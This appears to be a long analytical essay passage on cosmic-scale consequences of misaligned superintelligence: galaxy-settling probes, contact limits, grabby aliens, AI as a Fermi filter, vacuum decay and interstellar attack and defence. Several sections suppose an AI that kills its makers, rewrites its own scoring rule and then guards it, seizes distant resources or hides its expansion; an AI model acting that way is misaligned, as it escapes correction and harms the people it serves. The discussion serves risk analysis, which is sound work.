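The launcher stays at home, but the probe has to carry fuel for stopping. If its launch mass is m₀, the mass that arrives is m₁ and its exhaust leaves at speed u, the speed it can lose is

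Δv = c · tanh[(u/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)].

The exhaust speed depends on the fuel, and a slow exhaust requires a huge amount of it. Armstrong and Sandberg work through these cases:

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust speed | 4% of light speed | 8% | 57% |
| Travel speed | 50% of light speed | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass for a 30-gram replicator | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within range | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
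| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to power all the launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The times are based on a swarm that turns a third of the Sun's light into usable power and launchers, perhaps long rows of electromagnets, that waste half of that power. On arrival, the replicator lands on an asteroid, multiplies, builds another swarm and sends probes to nearly every star in its new galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to reach every star within range.

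Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about rocket efficiency and dust. If a fission rocket were half as efficient as they suppose, the launch mass would rise about 300-fold, to roughly 10,000 tonnes. A Dyson swarm would then need about six days to power the launches instead of half an hour, which is still a short time.

Dust looks more serious. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. If a probe has cross-section A and travels a distance d through dust with ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is e^(dAρ). For the farthest galaxies this gives about 31 probes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. Ten times as much dust would multiply the exponent by ten and raise the number to hundreds of trillions. They say that even leaving the Local Group would then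 be problematic.

Their formula suggests that probes could get around this by making shorter hops. Over 60 million light years, ten times as much dust would destroy only about one probe in seven, and the survivors could stop, multiply and send out more. Olson tested such hops on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies and found that routes with no hop longer than 60 million light years were on average only 1.1% longer than a straight line. Extra dust between the galaxies would therefore make direct flights impractical but would not stop the expansion.

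Other parts of the design seem harder to believe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can pack itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. A 35-tonne probe made mostly of uranium would then be a needle about 18 km long. They also rely on other people's proposals for the details of the launcher. Even if it accelerated at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, a probe would need a track almost as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun to reach half the speed of light. Lasers could push a probe without a track, and a magnetic sail might let it brake without fuel, but nobody has shown that either would work at these speeds. The machinery would also have to work after a flight that could last billions of years.

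No known law of physics rules out the journey, but nobody knows how to build the equipment. Better measurements of intergalactic dust would help us judge whether the journey is feasible. We would learn more from a factory on the Moon or an asteroid that built a working copy of itself from local rock, because the swarm and the settlement of each new galaxy both depend on self-copying machines.

### How far would it want to go?

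An AI that wants titanium cubes, and doesn't care where they are, has a reason to use every galaxy it can reach. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even an AI that cares only about its home planet would gather distant resources, to build computers that improve its plans for the planet and fortifications that protect the planet.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, shows that this reason for expanding eventually runs out. Let R_max be the radius of the reachable universe, which only light could cover in full. Probes that travel at a fraction v of light speed can eventually get as far as vR_max. While a probe travels a distance R, light could have travelled R/v. A message home then has to cover R again. The new settlement can therefore send a message home only if

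R/v + R ≤ R_max, which means R ≤ vR_max/(1 + v).

Beyond that distance, the expansion of space carries the settlement out of contact before it can report back. Dividing that distance by the final radius, vR_max, shows that contact is possible only within the inner 1/(1 + v) of the final radius, or 1/(1 + v)³ of the final volume.

| Speed of expansion | Share of final radius in contact with home | Share of final volume out of contact |
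|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 91% | 25% |
| 26% | 79% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Nearly 100% | 50% | 87.5% |

If its probes travelled at nearly the speed of light, an AI that cared only about its home galaxy would gain nothing from settling beyond half the final radius, so seven-eighths of the volume would be worthless to it. Cargo from beyond half the final radius could never reach home, whatever the speed of the probes. A guard post beyond the contact limit would also be useless, because anything that passed it after the guards arrived could never reach the home galaxy.

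Sending probes beyond the limit would therefore bring no benefit, and Olson expects such an AI to stop there. Even within the limit, though, it could settle 2.5 billion galaxies, an eighth of Ord's 20 billion. The limit disappears if the settlers of each galaxy have their own reasons to settle the next one. Expansion would then continue even if their values drifted, as long as each group still expected some benefit from the next step. And if dark energy fades enough, no settlement will be permanently out of contact.

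Armstrong and Sandberg describe reasons a civilisation might expand even if it had no use for the galaxies. It might send "police probes" everywhere to stop dissidents from escaping, or to prevent rivals from gathering resources for an attack. A single superintelligence might have no dissidents, but it could still fear rivals. If it wanted only to protect its home, the contact limit would also apply to these probes. Inside the limit, it might leave the galaxies untouched and still prevent anyone else from living there.

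### Might it change its goal and stop?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a superintelligence designed by people would end up inert. His example is an AI that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. It gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one point per move, so the best possible score from two moves away is 98. If the AI can also rewrite its scoring rule so that every position scores infinity, doing so beats 98, and afterwards the AI has no reason to do anything.

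Designers might try to protect the rule, but a superintelligence is by definition better than they are at getting around the protection. Menezes makes an exception for systems that arise through evolution, because those that stop trying to persist die out. He also admits that a designed AI might start an evolutionary process before it rewrote itself. Stronger protection would give it more time to do this, so he concludes that protection could make the AI more dangerous.

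Häggström's point about changes of goal also applies here. The AI would judge the rewrite by the rule it already has. Under that rule, using a move on the rewrite leaves the tiles out of order and scores −1, so an AI whose goal is ordered tiles would refuse. Menezes's conclusion holds only for an AI whose goal is a high score, regardless of what the score measures.

Training might produce an AI that rewrites its own rule to get a high score, but that AI might not become inert. If it wanted its high score to last, it would have reason to protect the computer that stored the score, and more matter would help it do so. It could also launch probes before rewriting its rule. The copies might then go idle one by one, but any that didn't would keep multiplying. This is a form of evolution, so the expansion could continue for the reason Menezes himself gives. However, Armstrong and Sandberg's plan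 needs so few generations that this selection would have little time to work.

Researchers could let agents edit their own scoring rules and watch what they do next. If the agents stopped working, that would slightly support Menezes. If they left the rules alone, or changed them and then began to guard their computers, that would count against him. A superintelligence might behave differently from much weaker agents, so the result wouldn't be conclusive.

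### When expanding civilisations would meet

Even if an AI took the galaxies, humanity might have lost most of them to another civilisation anyway. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate how soon this might happen, starting from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and disappears only if another one displaces it.

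Evolution may have had to get through several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long, so most advanced life should appear around long-lived stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that civilisations like ours must appear early, because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no empty space for new ones.

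Their model has three inputs:

- The number of hard steps determines how sharply the chance of advanced life rises with time. Hard steps on a successful planet should be roughly evenly spaced. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left for complex life out of a window of 5.4 billion, which suggests about four steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate.
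- The date sets how often grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity might become grabby soon and that we live at a typical time for this to happen.
- The speed comes from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations. If one began a billion light years away and expanded at half the speed of light, we could watch it for about a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of light speed we would have only about 110 million years. Seeing nobody is therefore less surprising if they travel fast, and Hanson and colleagues infer a speed above half that of light.

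"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" (2021) estimates that grabby civilisations, which expand rapidly and prevent others from arising in the space they control, already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. If our descendants expand, they could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each grabby civilisation would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

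These counts include many small galaxies, so they aren't directly comparable with Ord's or Armstrong and Sandberg's totals. At the density that Hanson and colleagues use, the reachable universe contains about 38 billion galaxies, and humanity's share would be between one part in 1,300 and one part in 380,000. But the average galaxy in their count has about 100 million stars, so even 100,000 galaxies would contain 10¹³ stars. Bostrom used the same number of stars for the Virgo Supercluster, enough by his estimate for 10²³ biological people at once.

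The model depends on humanity being especially early, which it wouldn't be if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years. In that case there might be no grabby civilisations near enough to matter, and humanity could have had everything within reach. Astronomers can test part of this by checking whether planets around small, long-lived stars keep their atmospheres. Finding life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth would suggest that the origin of life wasn't a hard step.

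Seeing a grabby civilisation would be the most direct test of whether others settle the universe. If such civilisations change their territory only subtly, Hanson and colleagues expect astronomers to find faint circular borders across the sky. Seeing two could mean that our own expansion would be severely limited. Olson calculates that two civilisations three billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky would surround us if everyone expanded faster than about 76% of light speed.

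### How much would their presence reduce the loss?

If other civilisations are coming, whether they would make up for the loss of a human future depends on what the AI does. Suppose that the volume humanity could settle before meeting anyone would be worth 100 if humans settled it. Suppose also that others would fill a share *s* of it if nobody from Earth did, and that they would get *a* times as much value from each galaxy as we would. If the AI kills everyone but never leaves Earth, the loss is 100(1 − *sa*). If it fills the volume with worthless things, others cannot settle it and the loss is 100.

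Humans might also have stayed at home even without the AI. An AI that fills the volume then takes nothing from us beyond Earth, but it deprives the others of 100sa. With s at 90%, the losses are:

| What the AI does | Others' use worth half of ours | Worth the same | Worth 1.5 times ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone but stays on Earth | 55 | 10 | −35 (a gain) |
| Fills a volume that humans would have used | 100 | 100 | 100 |
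| Fills a volume that only others would have used | 45 | 90 | 135 |

An expanding AI is therefore dangerous even if humanity would never have left the Solar System, and the better the other civilizations are, the more value it destroys. If it expanded sooner or faster than humans would have, it would also take space that we would have left to those civilizations. The table leaves out the value of lives on Earth and counts whatever the AI makes as worth nothing.

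The other civilisations may be misaligned AIs. If half of them are, and they produce nothing of value, the average value of a is half what it would otherwise be. Someone who thinks that value depends on specifically human tastes will choose a low a, whereas someone who expects capable minds to agree about ethics might put it near 1. Even seeing a grabby civilisation wouldn't tell us what a is, since a galaxy full of happy minds might look much like a galaxy full of factories.

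### Why AI is a poor explanation of the silent sky

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens if the universe has so many places where they could have evolved. One answer is a "great filter", an obstacle that stops nearly all civilisations before they become visible. The astronomer Michael Garrett proposes AI as that obstacle in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He assumes that AI, and later superintelligence, emerges early in the development of any technical civilisation. If civilisations then last only a short time, few would be sending signals at any given moment.

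This might explain why nobody sends radio messages, but an AI that destroyed its makers would still be there, and if it expanded, it would be easier to see than they had been. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. If each of those galaxies had by then produced just one AI that destroyed its makers, and only one in a million of those AIs had expanded, we would expect two or three to have reached the Milky Way by now.

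AI can therefore explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations only if it nearly always destroys its makers and then almost never expands. This could happen if, for example, civilisations used weak AIs to wage wars from which neither side nor the machines could recover. But the destruction would have to come before anyone launched probes in every case. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that some civilisations might spread across their own solar system, which would make them harder to wipe out, before they mastered the dangerous technologies.

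An expanding AI could also be hard to see. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly, and we probably wouldn't notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of conspicuous civilisations doesn't rule out quiet expansion by machines. An AI might have a reason to hide. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, uses game theory to argue that a civilisation should keep silent and destroy any other it discovers. In his game, however, striking first carries no penalty and always brings a benefit, so the advice to strike follows from the payoffs he chose.

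AIs could be common if they hide, but then their hiding would explain the silence. If Garrett is right that AI is the filter, his theory undermines part of the cosmic argument, because AIs would usually leave the galaxies empty for somebody else. Finding the ruins of many civilisations, with no sign that any of them had expanded, would be good evidence for his view, though astronomers would still have to show that AI had caused the ruin.

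### What our own existence might tell us

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, derive a more pessimistic conclusion from the fact that we exist. They use the self-indication assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random pick from all possible observers, and so favour theories on which more observers are in your situation.

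Let γ be the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, q the chance that one of them goes on to expand between galaxies, and v the speed at which it does so. The share of space that is still empty today is e^(−γqv³s), where s is a number that comes from cosmology. New civilisations like ours can appear only in that empty space, so the number of observers in our situation is proportional to

γ · e^(−γqv³s).

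A high γ produces many civilisations but leaves room for them only if qv³ is low. Nobody knows γ to within even a hundred orders of magnitude. Olson and Ord average over the possibilities, which divides the probability of each value of q by q and the probability of each speed v by v³.

If you think q is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, then after the adjustment you should be 90% confident that q is 10%, and your overall estimate of humanity's chance of expanding falls from 50% to 18%. The adjustment has a far stronger effect on estimates of expansion speed. If you were undecided between 10% and 90% of light speed, you should become 99.9% confident in the slower one.

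The probability q combines the chance of surviving until the technology exists with the chance of expanding after that. The adjustment lowers both, so a low q reflects a lower chance of survival as well as a greater chance that survivors stay at home. Olson and Ord conclude that the rule raises every independent risk that all young civilisations face, including risks in the near future.

The rule makes it more likely that an AI would kill its makers and never launch a probe, but that is only one way to fail, so the rule doesn't single out AI. It makes a misaligned AI that settles the galaxies less likely, because such an AI would fill space just as its makers would have.

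Philosophers dispute the rule because it can produce enormous confidence from almost no evidence. In Bostrom's best-known objection, two theories of the universe fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Physicists are about to run an experiment that would decide between them, but a philosopher who follows the rule tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Most people find this absurd. The main alternative is to reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. It also has strange results, such as the "doomsday argument" that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be improbably early among all the humans who ever live.

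Olson and Ord suggest some tests. A perfect survey of the sky that found no expanding civilisations would cancel the adjustment to speed, but it wouldn't change q. Only successfully starting our own expansion would restore the original estimate of q, and by then the warning would be too late to help. A more useful test is whether fast spacecraft are practical. The rule predicts that projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, a plan for tiny probes that travel at a fifth of the speed of light, will run into unexpected difficulties. If much faster craft prove practical, either the rule or the model of expansion is probably wrong, and the extra pessimism about survival loses its support. Failure would be weaker evidence, because ambitious space projects often fail for reasons unrelated to aliens.

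## Whether one actor could destroy a settled galaxy

Ord's settlement model makes a large civilisation fragile only because it assumes that one planet can destroy all the others. If no planet can do that, a hostile or careless superintelligence in a settled galaxy might ruin its own star system and get no further. Vacuum decay is the clearest candidate for damage that nobody could contain. Lasers, missiles and hostile probes are less exotic, but defenders might be able to stop them.

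### How a vacuum could decay

Physicists describe the world as fields that fill all of space, such as the electromagnetic field, and particles as small disturbances in those fields. The vacuum is the state without particles, in which every field has settled at the lowest energy available to it. These settled values affect everything else. The Higgs field, for example, gives electrons and quarks their masses, so chemistry would be impossible if its value were very different.

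A field may have settled at a value where its energy is lower than at nearby values but not the lowest possible. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the Higgs field to a boulder at the bottom of a valley, with a possible lower valley farther out. If the lower valley exists, it is the true vacuum and ours is a false one. Physicists also call a false vacuum metastable because it can last a very long time but could still change.

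The change would begin in one small bubble of true vacuum. *Destroying the universe* compares this to gas coming out of a fizzy drink. Filling a bubble with true vacuum releases energy in proportion to its volume, but making its wall takes energy in proportion to its area. In the simplest model, a bubble of radius R has a total energy of

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε,

where σ is the energy needed for each unit of wall and ε is the energy released by each unit of volume. If both equal 1, the energy is 8.4 at a radius of 1, rises to a peak of 16.8 at a radius of 2, and falls back to zero at a radius of 3. A bubble smaller than 2 loses energy by shrinking, so it disappears. A bubble larger than 2 loses energy by growing, so it keeps growing. Small bubbles may form and vanish constantly without doing any harm, which is why a false vacuum can last so long.

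The energy released as the bubble grows goes into its wall. Volume increases faster than area, so each unit of wall gets more and more energy and speeds up. If a random fluctuation creates a bubble of radius R₀ at rest, the speed of the wall when the bubble has grown to radius R is

v = c√(1 − R₀²/R²).

The bubble is expanding at 99.5% of the speed of light when it reaches ten times its starting radius, and at 99.995% when it reaches a hundred times. A bubble in the Higgs field would start out far smaller than a proton, so its wall would be moving at almost the speed of light before the bubble was as big as an atom. Light from the bubble's formation would arrive only just ahead of the wall, which would destroy everything it reached.

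New kinds of life would probably not arise inside a bubble of vacuum decay to replace what it destroyed. The physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated in 1980 that the space inside would probably collapse under its own gravity before they could develop.

### Is our vacuum a false one?

The Standard Model, the best-tested theory of particles, suggests that the Higgs field has a lower valley, if the theory still holds at energies of about 10¹⁰ GeV. (A GeV is roughly the energy in a proton's mass.) The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, reaches about 10⁴ GeV, so the theory would have to remain correct at energies about a million times higher than anyone has tested in a laboratory.

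The prediction also depends on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable only if that mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured value as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV. The gap is about one standard deviation, so the measurements favour a false vacuum without ruling out a stable one. Undiscovered particles that interact with the Higgs field could also change the answer. Even if our vacuum is false, it should last far longer than the age of the universe unless somebody disturbs it.

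Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. They identified 105 researchers through publications on vacuum decay and expertise in related fields, and 20 replied. Of those, 17 had published on vacuum decay and 10 were professors. On average, respondents gave a 46% chance that our vacuum is only metastable and, if it is, a 19% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make it decay.

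Almost nobody gave an answer close to either average:

| Question | Low answers | Middle answers | High answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is our vacuum only metastable? | 7 people at 0–10% | 6 people at 50% | 7 people at 70–95% |
| If so, could technology make it decay? | 11 people at 0% | 1 person at 10%, 1 at 50% | 5 people at 90–100% |

The second row accounts for only 18 of the 20 people, and its counts don't fit the published average of 19%. With five answers of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10%, the average for all 20 would be at least 25.5%, whatever the other two people answered. Either the average or one of the counts must be wrong.

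People who disagreed on the first question mostly agreed about the physics. Fourteen of the twenty explanations acknowledged that the Standard Model predicts metastability, and nearly all of these added that the model probably fails, or may need changing, at such high energies. Some people concluded that the prediction is worthless and gave a low number, while others relied on the model as the best theory available and gave a high one. Several who answered 50% meant that nobody can know.

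On the second question, four of the people who answered 0% argued that if anything could trigger decay, that would already have happened somewhere in the universe's history. Three said that it would take too much energy or that quantum field theory doesn't allow it. The five people who gave high answers argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden, in his comments on Stone's essay, offers a counterexample. The laws of physics describe how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kg would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg.

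A sample of twenty is too small to represent the field, and it may be biased. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared news stories about dangerous colliders. Stone and his colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give lower answers, perhaps without realising it. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum version of the results by Stone, Wright and Saleh, notes that Chinese scientists could not open the online form. It also reports that the average answer to the second question rises to 36% among respondents who had published on the subject and were confident in their answers.

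### Could anyone set it off?

Existing colliders are not a danger. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists considered whether it might trigger vacuum decay. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* cites an estimate that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have already produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us. The collider was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions.

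But a civilisation trying to cause decay might do things that never happen by chance. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that about a thousand Higgs particles would have to overlap in a tiny region to trigger decay. The chance that an ordinary high-energy collision produces this overlap is very roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10⁴³⁴, so nature's 10⁴⁷ collisions were far too few to make it likely. This makes ordinary collisions very safe, but also weakens the argument that decay would already have happened if technology could cause it.

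Some physicists in the survey appealed to the heat of the early universe instead. The formation of the first atomic nuclei gives direct evidence of temperatures up to the equivalent of a few thousandths of a GeV. Physicists generally assume that the universe was once far hotter, but nobody has direct evidence that it reached 10¹⁰ GeV.

According to *Destroying the universe*, triggering vacuum decay would take less than a kilojoule of energy, about what it takes to lift an adult one metre. The hard part would be getting enough Higgs particles into exactly the right state, because they decay almost instantly and nobody can steer them directly. Any attempt to produce so many would also create debris that would probably ruin the arrangement. More heat wouldn't solve this, because the process remains exponentially unlikely at every temperature. Dense matter would make it harder still, since it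 tends to stabilise the vacuum.

Some physicists think that microscopic black holes could make vacuum decay much more likely, while others calculate that it would remain exponentially unlikely. Creating such black holes would probably take engineering on the scale of a galaxy.

The Higgs field may not be the only source of instability. String theory, a leading attempt to combine gravity with quantum physics, predicts an enormous number of possible vacua, nearly all of them metastable. Nobody knows how a civilisation would trigger a decay of this kind. *Destroying the universe* combines its guesses about the two routes as follows:

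| Route | Chance that the vacuum could decay this way | Chance that a civilisation could trigger it if so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs field | 70% | About 15% | About 10% |
| Quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| At least one of them | | | About 25% |

The 15% in the first row combines a 10% chance of arranging the Higgs particles directly with a 6% chance of using black holes. According to the essay, triggering is probably impossible even for a civilisation that controls a galaxy, with a 25% chance that it is possible. Most of that 25% comes from quantum gravity, where the essay describes the 20% as a guess about a process that nobody seems to have studied in detail.

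Multiplying the survey's two averages gives about 9%. This is only a rough comparison, because averaging each person's own product could give a different number. Both figures are well below the 50% that Stone used for vacuum decay in his first essay. Finnveden pointed out that 50% was roughly the survey's estimate of the chance that our vacuum is metastable, which leaves out the difficulty of triggering decay. Stone's guesses left a 58% chance of a real danger even if defence wins. Replacing his 50% for vacuum decay with 25% lowers that chance to 37%, and replacing it with 9% lowers it to 24%.

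A superintelligence would also need a reason to destroy the galaxy. One that wanted titanium cubes would have a reason not to, because it would lose all its cubes. *Vacuum Decay* suggests that somebody might trigger vacuum decay by accident, in research whose risks they thought acceptable, or build the means to trigger it as a threat. Edward Teller, who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, once proposed a far larger bomb called Sundial, which would have been useful mainly for threatening people. Deterrence would not work on the kind of AI that worried Stone, one built to end suffering whatever the consequences.

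### How much of the reachable universe would survive?

Vacuum decay would destroy any galaxy in which it began. Space does not expand inside a galaxy, so the bubble of decay would cross the Milky Way within about 100,000 years. But the bubble would not destroy everything in the reachable universe, because the expansion of space would eventually carry some galaxies beyond its reach.

An appendix to *Destroying the universe* models how much would be left. Settlers leave home at the speed of light, and each galaxy has the same small chance of triggering decay as soon as they arrive. Let N be the expected number of triggers in the whole reachable universe, and measure distances as fractions of its radius. A trigger at distance r from home happens only after the settlers have travelled that far, so its bubble has a distance of 1 − r left to cover. It destroys a galaxy at distance s from the trigger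 if

r + s ≤ 1.

For a galaxy at distance d from home, the places where a trigger would be fatal form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with home and the galaxy as its two focal points. Its length is 1 and its width is √(1 − d²), so it fills (1 − d²)/8 of the reachable volume. The expected number of fatal triggers is therefore N(1 − d²)/8. If triggers happen independently, the galaxy's chance of avoiding all of them is

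exp(−N(1 − d²)/8).

The home galaxy, at d = 0, is in danger only from bubbles triggered in the inner eighth of the volume, because a bubble that starts more than halfway to the edge can never reach it. Galaxies near the edge are safer still, because settlers arrive there so late that almost no bubble has time to reach them afterwards.

| Expected triggers (N) | Home galaxy survives | Galaxy halfway out survives | Galaxy 90% of the way out survives | Share of all galaxies that survive |
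|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 91% | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 29% | 39% | 79% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.0004% | 0.008% | 9% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | practically never | practically never | practically never | 1.2% |

For large N, the surviving share is close to 12/N, and nearly all the survivors are at the frontier. If each galaxy has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering decay, N is 20,000 for Ord's 20 billion galaxies. Only 0.06% of them survive, but that is still 12 million galaxies.

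The model also counts a galaxy as destroyed even if its people flourish for billions of years before a bubble arrives. Much of the value of the reachable universe could therefore exist for a long time before being destroyed.

Slower settlers would do far worse. At half the speed of light, bubbles overtake the settlers, and even a galaxy at the frontier is within range of about 15% of triggers. With 100 triggers expected in the settled region, that galaxy's chance of surviving is about one in three million. The settlers could stay ahead if every galaxy took long enough to trigger decay, since a later bubble has less time to spread. At 99% of the speed of light, the delay would have to be roughly 170 million years. If galaxies took only a million years to trigger decay, the settlers would have to travel at more than about 99.994% of the speed of light.

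Two probes flying apart in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would still be exposed to each other's mistakes, although one reader suggested otherwise in the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Speeds do not simply add up in relativity. If each probe leaves home at 70% of the speed of light, their relative speed is about 94% of it, so a signal or bubble from one can still catch the other. Only the expansion of space eventually separates them for good. The reader also noted that the Local Group will be cut off from the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years. After that, only mistakes made within the Local Group could harm its people.

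### Attack and defence between star systems

If nobody can trigger vacuum decay, a hostile superintelligence would have to beat its neighbours with weapons of limited reach. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone expected it to succeed. He wrote that war has usually favoured defenders, but that the power to destroy has always exceeded the power to build or protect. For example, countries take thousands of years to develop, yet nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. He inferred that the most advanced weapons would eventually defeat any defence.

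Nuclear weapons are so effective partly because cities stay where they are and missiles reach them within minutes. Finnveden thinks distant targets are harder to destroy, because an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a small spot, and the target can move randomly so that the attacker doesn't know where to aim. He puts the chance that attack has the advantage below 50%, though he isn't very confident, since this is only one argument.

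A space habitat can evade a distant laser by changing its speed slightly. Suppose an attacker fires at a habitat five light years away. The attacker sees the habitat as it was five years ago, and the beam takes another five years to arrive. If the habitat changes its speed by one metre per second in an unknown direction during those ten years, it could be up to 315,000 km from its expected position, nearly the distance from Earth to the Moon. A beam 1,000 km wide would cover about one part in 400,000 of the area where the habitat might be.

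A planet can't dodge like this. Its orbit is predictable for a very long time, so a laser could hit it without warning. Finnveden's argument therefore protects people in moving habitats much better than people on planets.

A missile can steer towards a moving target, and at 90% of the speed of light each kilogram would hit with the energy of about 28 million tonnes of TNT. But it travels more slowly than light, so a defender five light years away who saw the launch would have nearly seven months' warning. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would be 18 days. The defender could deflect the missile instead of destroying it. A sideways push of ten metres per second, one day before impact, would make it miss by over 800 km unless it could still steer. The attacker could respond by hiding the launch or by sending more missiles than the defender could handle.

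The defender's advantage grows with distance. An attacker in Andromeda firing a laser at the Milky Way would be aiming with information five million years out of date by the time the beam arrived, and the defender could have as much as 278,000 years' warning of a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light. The advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars, which is where wars inside a settled galaxy would happen.

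In his 2026 sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone has come to think that basic physics favours the defender, but he points out that the size of the advantage also matters. If conquering a star system takes three times the resources needed to defend it, equally strong neighbours are safe from one another. But an AI that has quietly taken four empty systems could overpower a neighbour with only one, and would then be stronger for its next attack.

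The other settlements might stop an attacker by joining forces. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* describes an argument by Janne Korhonen, then a graduate student in Finland, that even far more advanced aliens would be very unlikely to attack us. People usually fight wars over resources, and neighbouring civilisations might see the attack and join in against the attacker. That risk could deter an AI that wanted matter for titanium cubes. An AI that cared only about destruction would be harder to deter.

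All these calculations assume a physical attack, but a misaligned AI or a dangerous idea could also spread as information. Stone's sequel lists such ideas, which he calls "memetic hazards", among the four dangers that worry him most. Settlements that cut off communication to protect themselves would find it harder to cooperate against an attacker.

### Hostile probes

Self-replicating probes could avoid some of the problems of fighting over long distances by building their weapons close to the target. Stone's first essay quotes the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who imagines a civilisation releasing a single probe, which he says would have to happen only once. The probe would copy itself across the galaxy and use star-powered lasers to burn any planet that shows signs of technology.

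Finnveden objects that this scenario is about killing young civilisations before they can defend themselves. An advanced civilisation could watch for hostile probes and destroy them before they built anything dangerous. Stone now largely agrees, and says probes might be easy to defend against unless they reach uninhabited space and have time to grow there.

For example, suppose a probe's factories double in mass every year. Defenders five light years away see them five years late, and their ships, travelling at half the speed of light, take another ten years to arrive. In those fifteen years the factories grow about 33,000-fold. If the defenders first saw one tonne of machinery, they would arrive to find 33,000 tonnes, and if they first saw a million tonnes, they would find 33 billion. They would therefore need to detect the factories while they were still small, which would require monitors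 in empty star systems as well as in settled ones.

Stone suggests surrounding star systems with fields of debris, which would destroy anything flying through them at nearly the speed of light. Dust poses the same problem for Armstrong and Sandberg's probes. A hostile probe could slow down first, but that would make it easier to see and give the defenders more time.

Even a successful defence could waste much of the cosmic endowment. Stone says this would happen if every star system spent 90% of its resources on protection from probes and lasers, leaving only a tenth for anything worthwhile.

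### What physics could settle

One reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argued that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be almost impossible to wipe out unless our understanding of physics is deeply wrong. That fits the arguments about lasers and missiles fairly well. Faster-than-light travel, another of Stone's four worries, would undermine those arguments, because attackers could arrive before anyone saw them coming. Known physics offers no practical way to travel faster than light, but doesn't completely rule it out.

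The reader's claim is less secure for vacuum decay, because the possibility of a false vacuum comes from the Standard Model itself. More data on the top quark should help determine whether our vacuum is stable, but according to *Destroying the universe*, the necessary precision will come no earlier than the 2030s, from an upgraded LHC or a future collider. The essay's estimate would fall from 25% to 16% if the vacuum turned out to be stable against changes in the Higgs field, and would rise only to about 26% if the measurements confirmed metastability.

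The dispute about microscopic black holes matters more, and theorists may be able to resolve it without an experiment. The estimate rises to about 38% if such black holes make decay easier and falls to about 22% if they don't. Astronomers could also help by finding a small black hole left over from the early universe that is now evaporating. As it shrank, it would pass through the sizes at which it was most likely to trigger decay, so finding one would show that black holes don't have this effect. Nobody has confirmed a sighting.

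The overall estimate depends most on quantum gravity, which has very little prospect of being resolved soon, according to *Destroying the universe*. The paper's guess is that there is a 20% chance a civilisation could trigger this kind of decay. If that chance were 50%, the overall estimate would be 46%, and if it were zero, the estimate would be about 10%.

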